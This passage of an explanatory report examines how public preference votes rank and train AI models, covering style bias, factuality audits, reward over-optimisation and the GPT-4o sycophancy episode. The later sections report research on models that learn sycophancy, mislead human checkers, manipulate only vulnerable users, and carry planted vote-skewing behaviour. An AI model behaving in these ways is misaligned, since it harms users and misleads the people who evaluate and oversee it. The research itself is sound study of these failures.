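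To test whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 of the pages cited in about 800 conversations. An AI model split each answer into claims, matched every claim with its citation and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry formula. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so visitors rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

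Visitors may have voted for broader coverage rather than for the irrelevant citations themselves, since an answer that covers more ground probably has more citations of every kind. Some "irrelevant" pages were also close to the subject, for example where the model had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the source. But visitors clearly did not penalize bad citations, so a model developer who wanted to penalize them would need a signal other than these votes.

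Hou and colleagues report the opposite preference among researchers. In 12,249 SciArena comparisons, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by people with or working towards doctorates, mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points.

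The difference could come from expertise, or from the two studies counting different things. Search Arena counted the sources cited, whereas Hou and colleagues counted citations while holding the variety of sources constant, so a higher count in their analysis mostly means citing the same papers again. Both groups of voters may therefore like a broad range of sources. The groups do differ on mismatched citations, but that contrast rests on 169 comparisons, and spotting a missing reference takes less work than reading the page behind a link.

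### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to study than length because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader first judge whether the user's claims were valid. The grader then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made a claim.

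Besides Chatbot Arena's votes, they used the five-country Community Alignment dataset and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. For HH-RLHF, hired crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the request themselves. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

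| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since it also appears when the user is right. The 23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the worrying figure. For example, someone who has treated a friend badly and asks for approval tends to vote for the answer that gives it. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, the preference reversed slightly, to −3.5.

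A stricter measure gives much smaller numbers. In Chatbot Arena, only the winner wrongly agreed with the user in 10.9% of pairs, and only the loser did in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Visitors reacted more strongly to answers that wrongly contradicted them. In Chatbot Arena, such an answer lost to one without this fault in 6.3% of pairs and won in 2.2%. Training on these votes would reward a model for contradicting users less, and it might then also contradict them less when they are wrong.

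It is not settled why the datasets differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it depends on who judges and what the organisers ask for. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually judge replies to their own claims, while panel members in a study of values may be more detached. But nearly 70% of pairs in Community Alignment showed no difference in agreement, so its voters had less to choose between. When a factual claim was invalid, the dataset's American participants also preferred the more agreeable answer, by 10 points in a sample of 375 pairs. Recruiting a panel therefore doesn't guarantee that voters will penalise flattery.

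These results depend heavily on the AI grader. It matched human labels on about 92% of test items, but when two other AI models graded the same answers, the share they flagged for wrongly agreeing ranged from 31% to 42% depending on the grader. A 2-point gap is small compared with that 11-point range. Still, all three graders found that winning answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset. The margins are also not adjusted for length, formatting or model quality, any of which might correlate with agreement.

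In an experiment with altered answers reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, so they had no overall preference for it. Language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. Public votes as a whole contain only a weak preference for unjustified agreement, even though sycophancy became notorious with OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. That preference is strongest on personal and moral questions, where users have the most at stake in being told they are right.

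### Correcting scores for style

Leaderboards try to remove the influence of appearance with a method called style control. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it there by adding style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …))).

As before, a and b are the models' scores. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each g is that feature's weight, which is the same for all models. The software estimates the weights and scores together from the votes.

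The fit can separate a model's popularity from the popularity of its style because the model's answers vary in style. If a model usually writes a lot of bold text, and wins less often when it uses little, the fit attributes part of the model's success to the bold text.

For example, a model that beats its rival in 60% of votes leads by 0.405 in log-odds, or 70 rating points. Suppose its answers average two standard deviations more bold text than its rival's, and each standard deviation is associated with 19% higher odds of winning (0.174 in log-odds). Formatting then accounts for about 0.348 of the lead. The remaining 0.057 equals about 10 points, so the model would win only about 51% of votes if both used the same amount of bold.

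The result depends on which features the operators include. LMSYS used length, headings and lists, and acknowledged that what counts as a distorting influence is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone. The resulting correction is Arena's *sentiment control*, and its developers note the limitation that cheerful answers may also be better ones.

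Applying style control can change a leaderboard's rankings substantially. The compar:IA leaderboard applies it by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In the French research data, correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

The ranking with GPT-5.3 in first place may look more plausible, which is only weak evidence that it is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't use votes. Across 38 models that could be matched with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, the index had a correlation of 0.72 with the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 with the ranking corrected for formatting, and 0.64 with the one corrected for everything. The formatting correction also slightly lowered the correlation with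 all six of the more specialised tests. None of the decreases from the formatting correction was statistically significant, and the Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The tests therefore don't show that style control made the ranking worse, but they also don't support the idea that it brings the ranking closer to ability.

An earlier paper, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), applied a similar correction to a benchmark with an AI judge, estimating what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction brought the AI judge closer to Chatbot Arena's human voters, but this result doesn't show whether those voters were right.

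In the French votes, preferred models format their answers more, with a correlation of 0.60. Two explanations predict this correlation and fit the votes equally well. Bold text may impress visitors whatever the answer says, in which case style control removes a distraction. Or better models may use bold text to organise their answers more clearly, in which case style control removes part of what made the answers good.

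The second explanation has some support. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they read. Those people were learning from teaching materials rather than choosing between two chatbots, so the finding only partly applies here.

An arena's operators could test whether formatting changes votes by showing the same text with and without bold at random. They would still have to decide whether that influence is legitimate. If visitors choose the bold version because they can find the main point faster, they have a good reason. Style control also can't detect false statements, so if two answers have the same length and formatting, it leaves the vote between them unchanged even when one is wrong.

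### Checking the facts directly

By July 2026 Arena had added an optional ranking that combines votes with an audit of factual claims. Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims from both answers. It keeps only objective claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, which excludes opinions such as whether he is doing a good job. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims with verified labels, so that claims rated 80% likely should be true about 80% of the time.

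The next step turns the probabilities into something like a vote. If tA and tB are the average probabilities for the claims in each answer, then

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tA − tB) / T)),

where T controls how much a given gap counts. Suppose A's claims average 0.94 and B's 0.80. With T at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, A gets 0.80 of a win.

Arena then fits one set of model scores to the votes and the factuality results together, by minimising

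loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results,

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The factuality weight w is 25% by default. With only two models, and with each loss averaged over its own battles, the best predicted win rate is simply the weighted average of the two results. If visitors prefer B by 60 to 40 but A's factuality results average 0.80, A's combined share is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. The audit exactly cancels B's popularity.

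Many answers contain no checkable claims, and Arena has separate rules for them.

| Checkable claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | The formula above |
| Only one answer makes them, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one answer makes them, and they are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither answer makes any | Battle counts only through the human vote |

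An answer without claims therefore never loses on factuality. Arena wants to penalise confident false claims without penalising answers that make none, and it relies on human votes to mark down models that avoid saying anything useful.

Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims in this way, from about 130,000 battles in its general text arena and 40,000 in its search arena. In the text arena, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If each claim had the same, independent chance of being false, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

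Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity and factuality. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply.

The weak positive correlation means that visitors do not favour inaccurate models overall, but their votes contain little information about accuracy. Errors in the audit's fact-checking may have lowered the correlation. The correlation is also based on averages for whole models, so we can't tell from it how often the less accurate answer wins an individual battle. Arena could publish that figure, because it has the votes and the audit for the same battles.

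### Weak points of the audit

The audit replaces one group of fallible judges with another. AI agents that search the web can repeat a mistake that is common there, and the models they check may have learned the same mistake from the same pages. Having 2 million labels doesn't correct a shared mistake, just as more votes don't correct a shared prejudice. Adjusting the probabilities makes them right on average for the kinds of claims in the reference set, but they can still be too high for one subject and too low for another.

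Small errors by the agents may also have a large effect on the result. Arena sets T so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Most human votes are complete wins or losses, so the formula presumably has to turn even modest gaps into results close to 0 or 1. If the agents wrongly reject one claim in an answer with five, the answer's average drops by up to 0.2, which could be enough to decide the battle.

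Averaging gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong release date for a film lowers an answer's score as much as a wrong dose of a medicine. Averaging also favours caution, because an answer with one safe claim can beat an answer with ten useful claims if one of the ten is doubtful. Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic" in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* and gives this as a reason not to rank on factuality alone. The audit also misses some kinds of false statement, such as a model's claim to have run a test that it never ran.

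Arena chose the 25% weight as a compromise. Its stated aim is to keep inaccurate models from the top while respecting what visitors prefer. It has published how the scores change at other weights, but visitors can't yet set their own. In the two-model example, B wins at any weight below 25% and A wins at any weight above it. More votes or fact-checks can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much accuracy people should give up for a more helpful answer. Arena uses the same default weight for every question, though the best weight surely differs between a question about medicine and a request for a birthday poem.

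Arena says that inaccurate models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", but that depends on how popular the models are. If visitors preferred B by 70 to 30, B would have 57.5% of the combined result in the example, despite its poor record on facts.

### Whether voters' taste should count

One argument for leaving the votes alone is that only the visitor knows what he wanted, which may have been a short answer. For a poem or a letter of condolence, there is hardly any standard apart from whether people like it. Clear layout and a friendly tone are also part of the service, and Arena says that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do". On this view, every correction replaces the public's preferences with those of the leaderboard's operators.

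The available substitutes for voters also have biases, some of them worse. In the SciArena comparisons, where researchers showed no reliable preference for length, three of four AI judges favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 percentage points per standard deviation of length. None of the four significantly penalised the mismatched citations that human readers disliked. A developer who abandoned public votes as superficial and used AI judges without access to the sources could get even more superficial judgments.

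The argument against trusting voters on accuracy is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol can judge whether a reply is clear, but can't judge whether it is true without looking it up. They also vote right after reading, before they could find out by following the advice that it was bad. If they pass the advice on, the harm may fall on someone else. Arena justifies its audit on similar grounds, saying that people increasingly trust models on subjects they don't know and that models are getting better than people at checking facts.

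Both arguments are sound within limits, and they mostly concern different qualities of an answer. Visitors experience tone, clarity and convenience directly, so their votes are good evidence about those qualities. They don't experience accuracy directly, so their votes deserve little weight on it unless they have checked the facts. This favours an audit over style control where accuracy is the concern, because style control removes something visitors can judge for themselves and leaves the factual errors in place. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side, which at least lets readers see how much the correction changes the results. A developer who trains a model on the votes has to decide whether to apply the correction, because training needs a single reward.

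The harder cases are those in which a visitor knows about an error but still prefers the answer, perhaps because the rest of it is more useful. Overruling him then requires a reason other than ignorance of the error. An arena could find out how common this is by showing visitors the fact-check after they vote and letting them change their votes. Visitors who switch probably missed the error at first, while those who read and believe the fact-check but keep their votes prefer the answer despite the error.

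## What happens to a model trained on votes

Training can make a model consistently favor a style that voters only slightly prefer. In the French votes from compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise equal rival wins 52.6% of the time. If a reward model learns this preference exactly, training with a weak penalty amplifies it, as it would any other majority preference. At β = 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to write either version ends up writing the bolder one 74% of the time. An answer that is also longer and has a more varied vocabulary wins about 58% of votes, and the trained model writes it about 97% of the time. Few voters were asking for a model that always writes this way, and 42% chose the plainer answer.

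### When the reward rises and quality falls

This calculation assumes that the reward model correctly predicts what voters like. Its predictions are most likely to be correct for answers similar to the ones people voted on, but training moves the language model away from such answers.

Suppose the real quality of an answer x hundred words long is 0.6x − 0.1x², which is highest at 300 words. Visitors have voted only on answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model has learned the straight line 0.3 + 0.2x from their votes.

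| Length in words | Reward | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Up to 300 words, the reward is a good guide to quality, and training that lengthens the answers improves them. Beyond that, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. A 500-word answer is no better than a 100-word one, although its reward is 0.8 higher. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

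Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to score every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the public. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. When they drew several answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest reward, the large model's score followed the formula

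gain in real quality = d × (a − b × d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, held up better. The β penalty did not increase real quality at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

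A developer cannot find the peak by watching the reward, because the reward doesn't start to fall there. To find it, the developer needs fresh votes on the newly trained model or another test that wasn't used in training.

Arena's researchers ran into the problem with real votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a reward model on about 5 million votes between pairs of images and used it to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. When they used this reward alone, it kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The images drifted towards generic decoration and left out things requested in the prompt. Even the best version saved during training beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by the AI model Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 41.7% of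 those judged by GPT-5.4. The same training clearly damaged a second generator, Ideogram 4, which had a win rate of 26.6%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving public votes happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI described it a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the update that failed, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

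OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight and the primary signal 60%, the combined difference is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02. Training then favours flattery, even though the primary signal has the larger weight.

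Besides adding the thumbs signal, OpenAI changed how the model used fresher data and memory, meaning details kept from a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

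Before the launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These are similar to the signal the model had just been trained to increase, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

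Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test for. The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, partly because of user feedback. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions therefore helped to reveal the fault as well as to cause it. This may be because people who complain about a model's character are judging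 many conversations, while a thumbs-up rates a single answer that has just agreed with them.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These checks don't rely on user votes, but the company did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

### Training on arena data

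In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the audit of private testing on Chatbot Arena discussed earlier, Singh and colleagues also measured what a developer gains by training on the site's data. They trained models on mixtures with different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the arena, on which an AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

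LMArena responded that ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts without human votes, so the result does not show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. This objection is fair. It is also hard to tell from the experiment how much the votes themselves helped, because arena data includes visitors' prompts as well as their preferences, and training on similar prompts could account for much of the gain.

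The two sides would probably also disagree about whether such a gain is a fault. Singh and colleagues regard it as overfitting, in which a model adapts to a particular test instead of improving in general. But the prompts come from real people, and a developer may well want a model that handles them better. ArenaHard can't show whether the gain carries over to other work, which is what matters.

If arena data does help, access to it matters. Singh and colleagues estimated from each company's share of battles that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

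Meta went furthest in preparing for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that it tested 27 private variants on the arena in a single month during the run-up to Llama 4. Choosing the highest scorer among so many inflates its score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest scorer would have looked about 10 points better than it was. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined the same effect on 14 benchmarks that don't use votes, and corrected the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them.

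The variant that Meta had customised for human preference reached second place on LMArena in April 2025. When the platform added the version that Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd, a gap too large for luck of that size to explain. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the customised variant's battles, in which it tended to write long, chatty answers full of emoji. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests how much a developer can gain with voters by changing a model's style.

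### Ten models retrained on their own battles

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed public record of models retrained after a public vote. In its experiment, the developers were AI systems. Ten leading models worked as agents, running commands, writing code and starting training jobs without human direction, and no human chose the data or the method. Each agent began with the same NVIDIA model, which had about 30 billion weights and had not been trained for chat. To turn it into an assistant, each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls.

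Visitors then compared the ten assistants in a blind arena, online and at a research conference in San Francisco. On the third day, the organisers added NVIDIA Instruct as a reference. This is NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same starting model.

The organisers screened the votes more strictly than most arenas do. They counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from a browser if most of its votes failed this check. They also removed their own votes and others they judged noisy. Some battles included an off-topic answer to test attention, and visitors passed 100 of these 102 tests. Of the 1,685 ordinary votes in this first stage, 1,291 remained: 1,003 for one answer, 159 for a tie and 129 for both answers being bad.

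Screening for careful voting did not remove the preference for longer answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the short answers were inadequate, so not all of this preference is bias.

In the second stage, each agent received records of its own model's 213 to 276 battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes. It had three more days, 500 hours of GPU time and $150 to improve its model, and could also use any other legitimate data. A second arena then compared the new models with one another and with the unchanged NVIDIA Instruct. Of its 1,444 ordinary votes, 1,319 passed the checks.

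The table shows how each agent used its battles and what changed. The gap is the model's rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's, with style control applied. Harmful compliance is the model's score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. Lower scores are safer.

| Agent | Use of its battles | Median answer, in tokens | Gap to the reference | Harmful compliance |
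|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Preferred answers as examples | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Preferred answers as examples | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None in training | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Preferred answers as examples | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
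| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Preferred answers as examples | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Answers it rewrote itself | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models gained on the reference. Across all ten, the median gain was 28 points and the average was 44. An error in the reference's rating shifts every gap at once, so the eight gains are not independent. The 95% interval for that rating ran from 990 to 1,200 in the first arena and from 1,004 to 1,102 in the second. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the margin of error for the average gain above 100 points, so the ten models may not have improved on the reference at all, on average.

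The evidence is firmer for the DeepSeek agent's model, whose rating rose from 887 to 1,019, with no overlap between the intervals around the two figures. In the first stage, half of its answers had 61 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), and visitors ranked it last. For the second stage, the agent trained it on the winning answers from its battles, repeated 60 times among other data, and gave it new standing instructions. Its median answer length grew to 508 tokens. Since the ratings already adjust for length, the gain presumably reflects fuller answers as well as longer ones.

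Some agents did pursue length for its own sake. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its instructions and training answers accordingly. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints (saved versions of its model). By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone. But the Astra agent's model kept its place with much shorter answers, and the Step agent's model gained 98 points with no change in answer length.

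Models that gained with visitors did not tend to gain on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also ran every model on 20 benchmarks before and after, and measured progress on 12 of them as a share of the gap between NVIDIA's untrained model and NVIDIA Instruct. The median change was 2 points out of 100. The correlation between rating gains and benchmark gains was −0.19, which with ten models is indistinguishable from zero. The DeepSeek agent's model gained 172 rating points and 4 benchmark points. The MiniMax agent's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 benchmark points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring software reads.

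The MiniMax model's harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5, but the votes do not appear to be the cause. According to the agent's documentation, it trained the model on the model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems, not on its battles. Arena visitors still gave a higher rating to the model after it had become less safe, perhaps because few of them asked for anything harmful. Of the nine models whose agents did use their battles, three became clearly safer on this test and none became clearly less safe. On a test of social bias, however, the MiMo agent's model fell from 84.7 to 56.5 after training on preference pairs from its battles.

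The MiniMax model also had the third-largest gain in rating, so the votes may not explain the other gains. Every agent got three more days and more computing time along with the votes, and none got the extra time without them. Each agent ran only once, and the two arenas had different questions and at least partly different visitors. Huang and colleagues accept that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback. Comparing how agents used the votes doesn't show whether the votes helped either. The four that copied preferred answers all gained, while two of the four that trained on preference pairs dropped in rating, but the first group included the three lowest-rated models, which had the most room to improve. A cleaner experiment would give some agents the same battles with the votes shuffled.

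### Models that influence their own voters

A model trained on votes can raise its reward by changing what voters believe, as well as by adapting to the preferences they already have.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading or programming task was correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. No one had trained the model to deceive, but convincing wrong answers had earned the same reward as correct ones, so training made both more likely.

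*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the thumbs-up case with simulated users, played by a language model, who rated their conversations. Some users were easy to manipulate, for instance because they would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs again. The trained model learned to manipulate these users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

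A model trained on votes can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users, because its behaviour can depend on anything in the prompt. A reply that earns approval from one kind of user becomes more likely for that kind of user only. Ordinary quality checks may miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them, and average scores will look fine. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and having another AI model filter the training conversations. Both helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The users were simulated, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often training on real users' clicks causes it.

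*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a way to skew votes without fooling voters. Preference datasets often consist of answers from the model being trained, and a vote records which answer won but not why. If the model's better answers also contain something unwanted, voters who choose on quality will also promote the unwanted content. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built such a model. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and otherwise a poor answer that did not.

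They drew four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human judges in a survey produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. But when two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings instead gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with similar content.

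Training on this reward raised the share of all answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same result. A milder method, drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, raised it from 20% to 60%. With that method, Hahm and colleagues also amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements favoring the model's own preservation.

The effect depends on the link between the unwanted feature and quality. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, drawing 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%, but the share did not rise when they were no better. Mixing 5% of such pairs with ordinary ones caused amplification of about the original size.

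Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models scored the word itself negatively but still picked the answers containing it, because those answers were better. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of answers with the word to 59% and 67%, but they also limited quality, and the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third method produced a model that won more than 90%, but the share of answers with the word reached 100%. The bias weakened after several rounds of new comparisons, but quality fell too.

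Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises without anyone building it in. A public arena offers some protection because each vote compares answers from two different models. A developer that trains only on battles between its own variants would lose that protection. The simplest remedy may be to have voters compare equally good answers with and without the feature to see whether they want it, but someone has to notice the feature first.

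### Votes combined with written criteria

Arena's own attempt to train image generators shows that over-optimisation can be avoided. After the vote-based reward failed on its own, Ban and colleagues added rewards based on rubrics, which are explicit written criteria. For each of 10,000 training prompts, an AI model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object appears. A second AI model answered the questions for each generated image, and the share of yes answers became a faithfulness reward. Another checklist penalised unwanted additions, but only for prompts that called for a literal result, because a prompt such as "a country road in an Impressionist style" leaves room for invention.

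The researchers combined the three rewards by expressing each one in standard deviations above or below the current average and adding them up. This stops a reward with large numbers from dominating the total.

They then inspected 205 images on which the trained generator had done worse than the original, and found two recurring faults. It added garbled writing that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs even when the user had asked for a storybook illustration. The researchers trained a second version with a detector for each fault. If either detector fires, it acts as a veto and cuts any positive reward from the votes to zero. An image with +1.5 from the votes and +0.2 from the checklist would fall from 1.7 to 0.2. Images without the fault get no bonus, because the generator could learn to exploit that too. When the researchers added such a bonus, the generator's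 win rate over the original was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

Unlike RSI Arena, this work compared training with and without the votes. The table gives the win rate over the original FLUX.2-dev according to two AI judges.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
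| With the check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Final model | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The votes and the checklist improved the generator convincingly only when used together. The final model averages the weights of the versions trained with and without the detectors. Those versions mostly made mistakes on different prompts. The first judge's figures are probably a little high because the researchers also used that judge, on the same prompts, to choose the best of five saved versions.

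More votes also helped. With a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes, the generator beat the original 53.7% of the time. The win rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. Most of the improvement came by 100,000 votes, so a smaller arena might also produce a useful reward model. But these figures come from single training runs, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

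Visitors to the live arena confirmed the gain. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against its earlier version. Arena announced that the model had placed second, but the paper lists several models with higher scores, so that ranking presumably covers only some models. The voters in this final test come from the same public whose votes trained the reward, so the result is weak evidence of what people who do not use the site prefer.

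Voting also suits images better than text. Visitors know what they asked for and can see at once whether the picture shows it, but they often can't tell whether a written answer is true. A similar method for text would need checklists that cover facts, and the AI model applying them would have to be right about those facts more often than the voters.

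## How many coordinated votes it takes to move a result

A voter who misses a factual error still votes for the answer he prefers. Other voters want a particular model, answer or opinion to win, regardless of what they think of the two texts. Brigading is when a group organises such votes. The voters may be real people, such as forum members who follow a shared link to a poll, or one person may run hundreds of fake accounts. A brigade's votes all favour the same side, so they don't cancel out as careless votes do. The group can also choose when to vote and on what, which gives a small number of votes more effect.

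### Who stands to gain

Developers have the most obvious motive to manipulate votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that a model's rank affects which model people choose, and with it publicity, funding and revenue. Fans of a company might also manipulate votes without being paid.

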